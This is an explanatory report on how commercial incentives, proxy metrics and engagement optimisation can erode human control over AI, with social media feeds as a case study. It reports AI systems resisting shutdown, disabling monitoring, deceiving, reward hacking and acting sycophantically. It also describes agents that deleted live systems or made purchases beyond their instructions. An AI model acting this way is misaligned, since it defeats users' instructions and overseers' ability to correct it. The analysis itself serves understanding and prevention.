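# How commercial incentives and hidden design choices can lead to loss of control over AI

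## What losing control means and how incentives bear on it

Loss of control over artificial intelligence (AI) is a situation in which people can no longer reliably set goals for an AI system, or for the activities that depend on it, and get those goals achieved. The term covers both the familiar example of a machine that does not shut down when told to and slower cases, in which a company or public body hands over one task after another until nobody there can do the work, check it or change its direction. Commercial incentives matter in both cases. The firms that build AI systems earn money from usage, subscriptions and speed to market, and these rewards influence what they train their systems to do, how early they release them and how much human supervision they and their customers are willing to pay for.

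### Control as setting and getting goals

Much of the literature discusses loss of control without first defining control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, where a goal is a desired state of the world. The goal must not be certain to happen anyway, like the sunrise, and success must not come down to luck, as it does in a lottery. Because this definition does not require command over a machine, people can lose control without any AI system gaining it.

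The running example is a delivery company with a fleet of trucks and drivers. The company must be able to set goals and reset them when circumstances change. If bad weather closes a road, it has to send the parcels another way, delay them or cancel the delivery. A company that could only repeat its original instruction would soon fail at its larger goal of timely, affordable delivery. A firm that has bought an expensive AI system built around one objective may be reluctant to change that objective, because replacing the system would cost so much.

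The company also needs a working control loop, the repeated cycle of sensing what is happening, deciding what to do and intervening. It senses through scanners and customer complaints, its planners decide, and it intervenes with new routes, instructions and bonuses. The loop can break at any of these points. Chin and colleagues imagine a bus company that uses data from its timetable app to decide which routes to cut. Elderly passengers may hardly appear in those data, so the bus company may cut the buses they rely on.

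A loop is of little use if it can't act on what it detects. Chin and colleagues draw on Ashby's law of requisite variety, a principle from cybernetics that a system can stay on course only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances it meets. They distinguish what a system can do from what it will do in practice. A heating system may be powerful enough for a blizzard, but if its owner has capped the output to save fuel, the room will go cold even though nothing has broken. Cost-cutting often has the same effect. For example, an employer may keep a human reviewer but assign that person a thousand cases a day, too many to check properly.

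Finally, the goals of the parts have to fit the goals of the whole wherever they affect each other. A delivery driver who wants to learn the guitar after work harms nobody. But if the company pays a bonus for each delivery and counts a parcel as delivered once the driver scans its barcode at the address, the driver can scan the barcode and keep the parcel. The scan is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for what matters. If the driver keeps the parcel, the company has lost control of the delivery, even though the driver has not.

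One therefore always has to ask who is in control, and of which goal. Chin and colleagues write this as a function *f*(*g*, *s*), which takes a goal *g* and a system *s* for reaching it and returns yes or no. Somebody is in control of a goal if they have at least one system available for which the answer is yes. An AI developer could therefore be in control of one goal, such as its revenue, but not of another, such as how its product affects users.

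Watson and Brezovec reject the idea of control, arguing that outsiders can only disturb a political or social system and never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that the proposed alternative, observing such a system and shaping its conditions, is very close to what they mean by control. A more practical difficulty is that this definition is so broad that people have been losing control of things for as long as they have had goals. Policymakers still need a way to distinguish catastrophic losses of control from minor ones, such as a late parcel.

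### Sudden and gradual loss

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, distinguishes active from passive loss of control. In an active loss, an AI system undermines the people overseeing it, for example by concealing its actions, disabling monitoring or resisting shutdown. This can happen only if the system has the capabilities, has a propensity to use them in this way, and has been deployed somewhere that gives it the opportunity. Commercial pressure bears most directly on opportunity. Deployers decide what a system may access, and the report notes that they may face pressure to spend less on safeguards that are costly or slow to develop.

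People can lose control of AI passively, without any system rebelling. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) describes a process in which competitive pressure and trust lead people to delegate important decisions to AI, and the decisions then become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. Practitioners in security, investigations and AI safety described something similar in 14 interviews for *Signals in the Noise* (Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues, 2026). As AI systems prove useful, operators read the output less critically, lose track of what the systems have done and gradually transfer authority they never meant to give. This is expert judgement, not measurement, but current systems already have the abilities the mechanism requires.

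An AI system can also cause damage quickly without rebelling. In December 2025 AWS, Amazon's cloud division, assigned an AI system to fix a routine programming fault. The system deleted and rebuilt the live environment, and the service was down for 13 hours. Bollinger and colleagues consider this a case of a system working as designed. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) therefore sorts cases by cause instead of speed. Adversarial loss involves a system that seeks to undermine control. Accidental loss includes both fast failures, such as automated systems that compete for energy or money until they exhaust the supply, and gradual disempowerment, in which people lose influence step by step as AI replaces them in the economy, government and culture. An accident calls for something like a circuit breaker, while an adversarial system calls for a response that can escalate.

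Researchers have gathered far more experimental evidence on active loss, though its quality is uneven. Uuk and colleagues assessed 19 studies of eight relevant properties, including deception, self-preservation and reward hacking (earning a high score in a way the people who set the score did not intend). They rated the case for loss of control "weakly plausible", which describes the strength of the evidence rather than the probability of losing control. Most of the studies used artificial settings, and none gave strong grounds for expecting the same behaviour in ordinary use. The systems dated from mid-2025 or earlier, so the rating already fails to reflect newer technology. It also does not apply to passive loss, the gradual route, which Uuk and colleagues left out of their study.

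### Degrees of loss, and where the definitions disagree

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish three degrees of loss of control in the *Loss of Control Playbook*, from the research organisation Apollo Research. They read 130 works, found 40 loss-of-control scenarios and kept the 12 concrete enough for an estimate of economic damage. They based the three degrees on where these 12 fell in severity (how many people suffer, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt the harm).

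A deviation causes some harm or inconvenience and is easy to contain. For example, a coding system wiped a company's live database after being explicitly told to change nothing, and OpenAI's Operator made a purchase without asking when the user had told it only to find the cheapest option. Bounded loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain, perhaps with great effort or expense. Eight of the 12 scenarios are of this kind. The other four are strict loss of control, which is total and permanent, as in human extinction. Stix and colleagues set the line between a deviation and a bounded loss at about $1.4 billion of damage, based on a 2011 United States government threshold for national-level events, adjusted for inflation.

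A weakness of the scale is that Stix and colleagues used the same estimate of economic damage for both severity and persistence, so their chart cannot distinguish a short, severe shock from a lesser harm that never stops. They also left out human disempowerment because they considered it too uncertain. Estimates of economic damage suit an event with a clear date better than a gradual handover of control. Stix and colleagues acknowledge this when they call loss of control a potentially "creeping problem", in which nobody can say when control was lost.

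Official definitions also differ. The European Union's Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". The 2025 edition of the *International AI Safety Report* limited the term to cases with "no clear path to regaining control", and Stix and colleagues pointed out that this left it unclear whether a case counts if recovery is difficult but possible. In the main text of the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues resolve this by including cases where regaining control is "extremely costly or impossible", but their glossary keeps the older phrase.

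| Source | What people lose | Does the deleted database count? | Does gradual loss count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chin and colleagues | The ability to set goals and reliably achieve them | Yes, for the database's owner and that goal | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | The ability to direct, modify or shut down a model | On a literal reading, though Stix and colleagues doubt that this was the intent | The definition does not mention it |
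| Bengio and colleagues | Control over AI systems, with recovery extremely costly or impossible | No | Under a separate heading, as passive loss |
| Stix and colleagues | Control over AI systems, with damage above about $1.4 billion | No, it is a deviation | Outside their scope |
| Uuk and colleagues | Developers' ability to predict or steer a system | Outside their scope, which is systems that seek power | Outside their scope |

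The definition of loss of control affects who has to act. If it means that a developer can no longer steer its own model, then a hospital or bank that can no longer work without the model has not lost control, and the developer has no reason to look for such dependence. The broader definition from Chin and colleagues covers these customers, so it is better suited to studying incentives, though the narrower definitions remain the better guide to emergencies.

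### Two senses of "opaque"

An incentive is opaque in one sense when the people it affects cannot see it. Suppose the delivery company privately tells its drivers to save time by scanning each parcel and leaving it on the doorstep without knocking. A customer whose parcel is stolen will blame a careless driver and never learn of the instruction. Somebody inside the firm knows about it, so disclosure would help. Bengio and colleagues use the term "institutional transparency" for the degree to which organisations publish such information.

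A design choice can also be opaque because nobody recognises it as a choice. The imagined bus company ignored elderly passengers because someone used the data at hand, not because anyone decided to. Chin and colleagues describe a related problem, articulation failure, in which people cannot reconcile goals because nobody has stated them, as when a chef and an assistant each salt the same dish. A disclosure rule helps much less with such unrecognised choices, since the firm has no recorded decision to disclose, and it may take an outsider to notice the pattern.

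Unintentional opacity can become deliberate. A product team might adopt daily usage as its target merely because the figure is available, and the company might later discover that the figure doesn't reflect some harm and choose not to disclose it. Both kinds of opacity are separate from the complaint that AI models are black boxes, whose outputs even their developers struggle to explain. A company can understand its own incentives well and still have little idea how its model works.

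### Terms from machine learning and economics

In reinforcement learning, a scoring procedure gives each of a system's outputs a numerical score, called a reward, and the training program adjusts the system to make high-scoring outputs more likely. After many repetitions, the system does what earns a high score, which may or may not be what the developer intended. Optimisation pressure is the strength of this push towards a higher score, and it can come from testing and the market as well as from training.

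People cannot score millions of answers by hand, so developers train a reward model to do it. Typically, raters compare two answers to the same question, and the reward model learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Developers then use the reward model's scores as the reward when training another model. They can also build reward models from other signals, such as whether a user pressed a thumbs-up button or came back the next day.

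An A/B test gives randomly chosen users different versions of a product and compares the results. Because the assignment is random, the company can attribute a sufficiently large difference between the groups to the change it made. But the test detects only effects that the company records and that appear before the test ends. A two-week test of engagement (time spent, messages sent, reactions, return visits) does not measure users' judgement two years later. In the control loop, A/B tests and reward models are both sensors, and what they do not detect tends not to influence the company's decisions.

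An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by acting on software, accounts or the world. A user can ignore bad advice from a chatbot, but an agent may already have sent the email or deleted the file. Stix and colleagues advise deployers to grant an agent only the permissions its task requires. However, much of an agent's value to customers comes from having wider permissions and requesting approval less often.

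An externality is a cost that falls on people who didn't make the decision. If the delivery company sets schedules so tight that its drivers block the road, the company saves money while other motorists lose time. Similarly, a developer that releases a system early collects the revenue, while much of the harm from its errors may fall on users or on people who never chose to use it. Unless laws, courts or lost business make the developer pay for that harm, even a well-informed and well-meaning manager has a financial reason to take more risk than the public would accept.

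### From metric to dependence

In the argument that commercial incentives can lead to loss of control, a company first chooses a metric, such as usage or a test score, because it is measurable and tracks income. The company trains its system towards that metric, and the system learns behaviour that raises the figure, including some that nobody asked for. The company releases the system when the figures look good, giving little weight to harms the metric does not capture. Competitors see the gain and follow, and a firm that pauses for further testing risks losing customers to rivals that do not. Businesses that buy the system then find human review slow and expensive, so they cut it back and lose the people most likely to notice problems. Over time, staff lose their skills and organisations rebuild their work around the system, until going back becomes too difficult to consider. A complaint,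 a lawsuit or a better product can interrupt this sequence at any point, but correction becomes harder the later it comes.

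## Why pursuing a measurable stand-in can defeat the goal

A company usually has a good reason for the metric it chooses. For example, people who find a product useful tend to come back to it, so a rise in return visits is some evidence that the product has improved. But once the company tries to increase return visits, its efforts can break the link between them and usefulness. Economists and AI researchers have worked out several ways this happens, and their results also help show when a proxy is safe to use.

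### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement of the problem comes from monetary policy. In 1970 the British economist Charles Goodhart and a co-author, Crockett, studied whether the money supply could predict output and prices. They found quite a stable relationship at first, but it did not last. According to *Changing Fortunes of Central Banking* (2018), Goodhart concluded that a statistical regularity will collapse when a government relies on it for control, which is now called Goodhart's law. The more familiar wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who was writing about the auditing of British universities in *'Improving ratings'* (1997).

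Neither version explains why the measure fails. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. The simplest, called regressional, requires only noise. Suppose a team tests fifty versions of a chatbot and keeps the one with the highest score. The score *M* is the true quality *G* plus random error, so the winner is probably both good and lucky. If quality and error are normally distributed with equal variance, only about half of the winner's lead over the average reflects higher quality. This happens with every inexact metric, but it is fairly harmless because the winner is still likely to be better than average.

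The extremal kind is more serious. A relationship that holds across the ordinary range may not hold far outside it. People who send a chatbot ten messages a day may well get more out of it than people who send two, but the team can infer little from this about someone who sends five hundred.

In the causal kind, intervening changes the relationship. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a planner who uses a model of wind speeds to decide where to build windmills. If the planner builds enough of them in one area, they slow the wind and the model no longer applies. Similarly, when a product team sends more notifications, return visits go up but the product is no more useful.

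Finally, in the adversarial kind, somebody with different goals exploits the metric, like the delivery driver who scans a parcel and keeps it. Goodhart returned to this problem decades later in *Goodhart's law and machine learning* (Hennessy and Goodhart, 2023), which models a prediction system that learns from honest data and is then used on people who alter their data to get a better result. The predictions become biased, but for some kinds of manipulation cost, Hennessy and Goodhart derive a training method that withstands the manipulation. A designer who knows how people will game a measure can therefore sometimes allow for it in advance.

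### A metric that works before it fails

A small example shows why a team may not notice the problem in time. Suppose a product team has 100 hours of work a week. It spends *a* hours on bringing users back and *b* hours on making the product's answers accurate. Both kinds of work have diminishing returns, so the true value of the product is

√*a* + √*b*, where *a* + *b* = 100.

The company measures only return visits, so its proxy is √*a*. The team starts by spending 20 hours on return visits, then devotes more and more of its time to them.

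| Hours on return visits (*a*) | Hours on accuracy (*b*) | Proxy (√*a*) | True value (√*a* + √*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 80 | 4.5 | 13.4 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 80 | 20 | 8.9 | 13.4 |
| 100 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

At first, moving an hour from accuracy to return visits adds about twice as much value as it removes. A manager who reviewed the figures at the halfway point would see that both the metric and the product had improved. After that, each additional hour moved removes more value than it adds. By the time the team spends 80 hours on return visits, the proxy has doubled, but the true value is back where it started. Moving the last 20 hours raises the proxy to its maximum and leaves the product much worse than it was at the beginning.

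This pattern also appears outside toy examples. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found similar curves in 2023 when they used reinforcement learning to optimise AI systems against a reward model. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano has applied the same reasoning to society as a whole.

### The general model

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, generalise the idea to any number of qualities. They describe the state of the world as a list of *L* attributes, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*ₗ), and assume people want more of each. True utility *U*(*s*) depends on all of them. They represent limited resources as a constraint *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *C* rises with every attribute. Each attribute also has a minimum below which it can't fall. The designer gives the AI system a proxy *P* that covers only *J* < *L* of the attributes, and the system changes the world step by step until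 *P* is as high as possible.

Their first theorem is that if this process settles down, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. If a missing attribute were still above its minimum, the system could shift resources away from it to raise the proxy further, so the process would not yet have settled down. This can happen without the system being hostile to the missing attributes.

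An attribute's minimum might be tolerable, so the second theorem adds two conditions. The first is compactness, which means that for every level of utility *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and *U*(*s*) ≥ *u* is closed and bounded. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes the result either infeasible or worse than *u*. The second is that some attribute missing from the proxy has a low enough minimum. If both hold, fully optimising the proxy eventually pushes utility down to *u* or below, however low *u* is and whichever attributes the designer picked. Compactness typically holds because of diminishing returns. As a system increases one attribute, each extra unit adds less utility relative to the resources it uses.

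Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. If no attribute can fall below zero, the highest possible utility is 20, reached when each attribute is 5. A system that maximises only revenue plus engagement quality raises those two to about 7.1 each and leaves the others at zero, for a total of 14.1. In their simulation, utility rises at first and later falls, whichever two attributes the system is set to maximise. The numbers are invented, so the example demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how much damage any real platform has done.

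### A dispute over the conditions

In *Against Proxy Optimization* (forthcoming in *Philosophy and Phenomenological Research*), Neth accepts the first theorem but argues that compactness is the wrong condition for harm. It is too weak because, without a sufficiently low minimum, optimising the proxy may still leave people better off. Suppose the product team starts with 20 hours on each task and 60 hours idle, which gives a true value of 8.9. If the team then puts all 100 hours into return visits, the true value rises to 10, even though nobody works on accuracy any more.

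Compactness is also too strong, because it excludes every case in which there is a limit to how bad things can get. Proxies can still do harm in those cases. For example, the product's value has a floor because nobody can spend fewer than zero hours on accuracy, but the team that began at 13.4 still ended at 10.

Neth proposes two replacements. Minimal Balance holds if every best achievable state has at least one missing attribute above its minimum, in which case maximising the proxy can't lead to a best state. Actual Balance is stricter. It holds if some missing attribute is above its minimum today and every achievable state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's state. Fully optimising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing. The team that starts at (20, 80) meets both conditions, since no plan with zero hours on accuracy is worth more than 10. The team with idle hours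 meets only Minimal Balance.

The size of the loss can be calculated too. Let *s*₀ be the starting state and *s*\* the state that maximises the proxy. Neth defines

ideal proxy loss = max *U*(*s*) − *U*(*s*\*)

actual proxy loss = *U*(*s*₀) − *U*(*s*\*).

For the team that starts at (20, 80), these come to 4.1 and 3.4. Finding out what really matters and pursuing that instead would therefore be worth up to 4.1 units of value.

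Neth's conditions are easier to apply than compactness. To check Actual Balance, a company needs only a ranking of outcomes, not an exact scale of value. It can ask whether a product with no accuracy at all, however popular, would be worse than the one it sells today. But Actual Balance comes close to assuming its conclusion, because once the first theorem has established that the missing attribute will hit its minimum, the harm follows in one step. Whether the condition holds must be checked case by case. Neth also concedes that all these results concern the long run, so they do not show how far a company can push a metric before the product starts to get worse.

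The first theorem also depends on the shared constraint, under which every attribute uses up resources that the others could have had. Some qualities don't compete like this. Faster software, for example, may be both more popular and more pleasant to use.

### Why weaker incentives can be better

Economists have found a closely related result about employees. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) tries to explain why so many employers pay fixed wages even when they have good measures of output. They argue that a bonus makes people work harder but also directs their attention to the tasks it rewards. If a school pays teachers according to test scores, teachers may spend more time on the basic skills in the test and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

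In their model, a worker divides effort between task 1, which the employer can measure, and task 2, which it can't. The best bonus rate for task 1 is

α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂)).

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the values to the employer of a little more effort on each task. The *C* terms describe how quickly extra effort becomes tiring, with *C*₁₂ describing how effort on one task affects how tiring the other is. The denominator accounts for risk, since the employer should pay a smaller bonus if the measurement is noisy (σ²) or the worker dislikes uncertain pay (*r*).

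In the top line, the ratio *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ is the amount of effort that leaves task 2 for each unit that goes into task 1. The bonus should therefore reflect the value of the effort gained minus the value of the effort displaced. Suppose each extra hour on the measured task takes half an hour from the unmeasured one, and an hour of the unmeasured work is worth twice as much. Then the best bonus is zero, even if the employer can measure task 1 perfectly.

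Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a builder renovating a house. The owner can easily check whether the builder finishes on time, but can't measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. If these are essential and compete directly with speed for the builder's attention, a bonus for punctuality would lead the builder to put all their effort into speed, so the owner should pay a fixed price instead. The argument assumes that people will do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus, which is plausible for many professionals but not for everyone. The conclusion also reverses if *C*₁₂ is negative, because effort on the measured task then makes the unmeasured one easier, and the employer should pay a larger bonus.

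Suppose a chatbot team's bonuses and promotions depend on weekly return visits, and nobody on the team measures whether users make better decisions after six months. If the team spends time on return visits instead of the quality of the chatbot's advice, the company may get a better product by cutting the bonus, although return visits would probably fall. Even careful, well-meaning engineers can do damage by responding to the bonus.

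Another remedy is to redesign the jobs. Holmstrom and Milgrom find that an employer should give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong incentives, and the hard-to-measure tasks to another, with weak ones. A company could pay its growth team bonuses and its safety team fixed salaries. But this works only if the company can separate the tasks. The same training run determines both how engaging and how truthful a chatbot is, so the growth team could easily undo the safety team's work.

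Evidence from ordinary firms is consistent with the theory but doesn't prove it. Holmstrom and Milgrom cite research which found that electronics companies were more likely to employ their own sales staff, rather than use independent agents, when individual sales were hard to measure. Their model predicts this pattern, along with lower commissions for the employed staff.

### From employees to trained systems

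Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. They treat a system's limited computation as its effort and the qualities of a good answer as its tasks. Each quality has a true weight *w*, and the evaluation gives it a reward weight *r*. A further number, λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation drives the system's behaviour. They then define a distortion index for each quality:

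*D* = λ*r*/*w* + (1 − λ),

which falls to 1 − λ for any quality that the evaluation leaves out. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the raters give user satisfaction twice its proper weight and accuracy 0.6 of its proper weight. The index is then 1.5 for satisfaction, 0.8 for accuracy and 0.5 for anything the raters never consider. The system puts too much effort into pleasing people. This is sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or their interests.

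Developers can often inspect a reward model, so they could estimate this index before release, which an employer can't easily do with a human worker. The index's ranking of qualities is more reliable than its absolute values. Wang and Huang take any index above 1 to mean that a quality gets too much effort, but this doesn't follow if another quality has a far higher index and draws the effort away. They also call reward hacking inevitable, but they prove only that some distortion is inevitable under their assumptions, and it may be too small to matter if λ is small.

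Their result on agents is more worrying. Each tool an agent can use needs checking, and so does each pair of tools that interact. If every pair matters, ten tools require at least 55 checks and twenty require at least 210. A company that only doubles its testing budget when it doubles the number of tools will therefore cover a smaller share of what could go wrong. In practice many pairs hardly interact, so the number of checks grows more slowly than this, but still faster than the number of tools.

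### When a proxy is safe enough to use

Companies can't avoid using proxies, which usually do no great harm. A proxy is reasonably safe if the company optimizes for it only moderately, checks the real goal often enough to notice a decline, and can stop or reverse its changes. It also helps if the qualities the metric leaves out improve along with it or have been getting more resources than they need.

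A proxy's past correlation with the goal is not enough to validate it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) recommends validating a proxy under the same selection pressure it will face in use. For a chatbot, this means the team should train a version to score highly on the metric and then have independent experts judge that version. Data about ordinary users of the old version can't show what optimising for the metric will do.

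Whether optimising a metric helps also depends on the kind of error it contains. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), if extreme values of true quality are more common than extreme errors, the top-scoring systems are good and optimisation stays useful. As extreme errors become more common, further optimisation first becomes useless and then harmful. User ratings could well have harmful errors of this kind, because a few kinds of answer, such as flattery, may earn very high ratings for reasons other than quality.

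More capable systems need better proxies. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study systems whose reward depends only on outcomes. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains an energy grid's software and earns reward for preventing outages and passing tests. An incompetent agent can do little damage because it would struggle to get its code accepted. They prove that, under their conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective tends to produce a catastrophe, while an agent with suitably limited capability produces something valuable. The proof assumes that nobody revises the objective, but companies revise theirs constantly, so it applies best to a system that has become too powerful or too deeply embedded for anyone to correct.

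Revision is also the main remedy in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model. They show that people can keep gaining if they regularly update the proxy to cover the attributes that currently matter most, provided that the system wastes nothing and does not change the world faster than people can react. The product team, for instance, would reward return visits until it reached 50 hours and then start to reward accuracy. Neth objects that this requires people to measure every attribute, when they used a proxy because they couldn't. Neth's more modest alternative is to stop as soon as things get worse, which only requires knowing whether true value is rising or falling. Even this can be difficult if the harm appears late or has several possible causes.

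*Better Call Reward* (2026) suggests using the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over a recent stretch of training as a warning sign. It should be close to 1, and a drift towards zero or below means that the proxy is failing. In the 100-hour example, the proxy and the true value move together until the halfway point and in opposite directions afterwards. To use this test, a company has to measure the real goal on at least a sample of answers, perhaps by paying experts to review a few hundred a week. It must also be willing to act on the result while the metric, and quite possibly the company's revenue, is still going up.

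## Social media feeds ranked by predicted engagement

Social media companies were optimising for engagement well before chatbots became popular. Researchers can now use leaked documents and several large experiments to check some of the theory of proxies against products that billions of people use.

### How platforms rank a feed

Users of X (formerly Twitter) write about 400 million posts a day, but each user reads only a few hundred, so the platform has to choose which ones to show. According to *Designing social media content recommendation algorithms for societal good*, platforms earn their money from advertising, so their general aim is to keep people entertained. This aim is too vague to choose between two posts, so engineers replace it with actions the platform can record, such as likes and replies.

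For each candidate post, a model trained on past behaviour estimates the probability *p* that this user will take each action. The system multiplies each probability by a weight *w*, adds up the results and sorts the posts by their totals:

score = *w*₁*p*₁ + *w*₂*p*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*p*ₙ.

People choose the weights applied to the probabilities that machine learning models predict. *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021), a Wall Street Journal report based on internal documents, lists the points Facebook gave each type of interaction from 2018. A like earned one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned five, and a significant comment, message or reshare earned 30. Facebook then multiplied the points by an amount that depended on whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

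Suppose a user has a 20% chance of liking a photo of a friend's dog, a 2% chance of leaving an emoji reaction and a 1% chance of writing a comment. Facebook's weights give 1 point for a like, 5 for an emoji reaction and 30 for a comment, so the photo scores 0.20 + 0.10 + 0.30 = 0.60. For a post that insults a politician, the chances are 5%, 5% and 4%, so it scores 0.05 + 0.25 + 1.20 = 1.50 and ranks above the photo. If every action were worth one point, the photo would win by 0.23 to 0.14. The weights alone put the insult first, even though nobody told the system to prefer insults.

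### Facebook's 2018 change

In late 2017, Facebook users were commenting, liking and resharing less than before. According to Metz, a CNN Business reporter, the company quickly planned a new metric that December, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), and introduced it in early 2018. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, publicly presented it as a way to bring friends and family closer, and predicted that people would spend less time on the site. Employees also had a commercial reason for the change, as they feared that users might eventually leave altogether.

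The change largely worked for Facebook's business. Time on the platform fell, as Zuckerberg had predicted, but the decline in comments slowed and the number of daily users mostly improved. Users also found posts from close friends more meaningful than posts from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many felt their feeds had got worse.

Publishers and politicians had started to tailor their posts to the formula, an adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Jonah Peretti, who ran the online publisher BuzzFeed, complained to Facebook that its most divisive material was spreading widely while posts about self-care and animals struggled. Peretti had a stake in the matter, since BuzzFeed had just lost 13% of its traffic, but Facebook's own researchers heard much the same from political parties in several countries. One Polish party's social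 media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%.

Facebook's staff proposed several corrections, including reducing a boost called "downstream MSI" (meaningful social interactions). It raised a post's rank if the system predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. In early tests, reducing this boost for civic and health posts reduced false content, and Facebook made the change for those categories in spring 2020. When staff proposed extending it, Zuckerberg was willing to test the idea but, according to a colleague's memo, said, "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact." In 2021 the company began to expand tests that gave less weight to predicted comments and shares on political posts.

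Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, report that Facebook began counting every emoji reaction, including the angry one, as five likes in 2017. An extract from the article in Machine Learning Times quotes an employee's early warning that favouring controversial posts could let in more spam and clickbait. In 2019 the company's data scientists confirmed that posts with angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news. By September 2020 a reaction earned between zero and two points, according to *How Facebook Fills the Feed*. Facebook eventually cut the value of the angry reaction to zero, and *Facebook prioritized 'angry' emoji reaction posts in news feeds* notes that this had no effect on engagement, so the company had apparently kept a harmful weight for years without needing it.

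The sensing part of Facebook's control loop worked reasonably well. Staff surveyed users, listened to publishers and found the part of the ranking formula that was doing damage. The decision part was weaker, because the company judged proposed corrections to its "meaningful social interactions" (MSI) metric partly by their effect on MSI. A company that does this will tend to accept only corrections that do not lower the metric.

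These documents come from a collection that the whistleblower Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave to Congress. They record what employees believed, and some of those employees disagreed with one another. They don't establish that Facebook made any country more divided. A company spokesman pointed out that some partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed.

### What users say they want

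People may click on posts they would rather not see. To find out how often this happens, Milli, Carroll and colleagues recruited 806 Twitter users in February 2023 for their paper *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). A browser extension collected the first ten tweets in each person's ranked timeline and the ten latest tweets from accounts they followed. The users then rated all of these tweets in random order.

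The ranked tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD, a measure of how widely ratings vary), and more hostility across party lines, by 0.24 SD. Users wanted the ranked tweets very slightly more overall, by 0.06 SD, but wanted the ranked political tweets less, by 0.18 SD. Twitter's A/B tests had found that people spent more time on the ranked timeline. Engagement was therefore a tolerable proxy for what users wanted with most tweets, but a poor one with political tweets. A company that measured only total time spent would not have seen this difference.

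Instead of ranking posts by predicted engagement, a platform could ask users what they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by taking the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and keeping the ten they most wanted to see. The resulting timeline was less angry and hostile, but almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. A platform might do better because it could choose from far more than twenty tweets, but what users say they want is also a proxy, as engagement is.

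*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) found a related mismatch between the values of 715 American users of X and the posts the algorithm promoted to them in autumn 2024. The study used a language model to label the values that posts expressed, such as tradition or caring, and compared these with the values the users said they held. Posts from accounts that people followed matched their values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30. But the posts the algorithm promoted from those accounts tended to express other values, with a correlation of −0.15. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a repeat of the study it disappeared for Republicans.

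Replies may explain part of this, because people often reply to posts they disagree with. Code that Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If users argue with posts they dislike, the system will show them more posts like those. Epstein and colleagues have not tested this loop experimentally, and their data on individual reactions come from only 149 people.

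### Experiments on political attitudes

A feed can irritate people without changing their politics. Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) ran the largest test during the 2020 United States election and reported it in *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*. They worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram but could not censor the findings. They randomly gave some of the roughly 23,000 Facebook and 21,000 Instagram participants a chronological feed for three months (Princeton SPIA, *Social Media, Polarization, and the 2020 Presidential Election*, 2023).

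People with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms. On Facebook they saw less uncivil content, but on both platforms they saw more political content and more from untrustworthy sources. Their political knowledge and polarisation, including hostility towards the opposing party (affective polarisation), did not change significantly. Two companion experiments, one removing reshared posts and the other showing fewer posts from like-minded sources, also found no significant effect on polarisation. The project's leaders suggested in UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* (2023) that three months might be too short, or that people had other sources of information.

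Facebook was also changing its ordinary feed at the time. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that the company introduced 63 emergency measures around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. They estimate that these measures cut the share of news views going to untrustworthy outlets by about 24%. Guess and colleagues were therefore partly comparing the chronological feed with an algorithmic feed that showed less untrustworthy news than usual. This mainly undermines the finding that the normal algorithm reduces exposure to untrustworthy sources. How much it affects the findings on attitudes is less clear.

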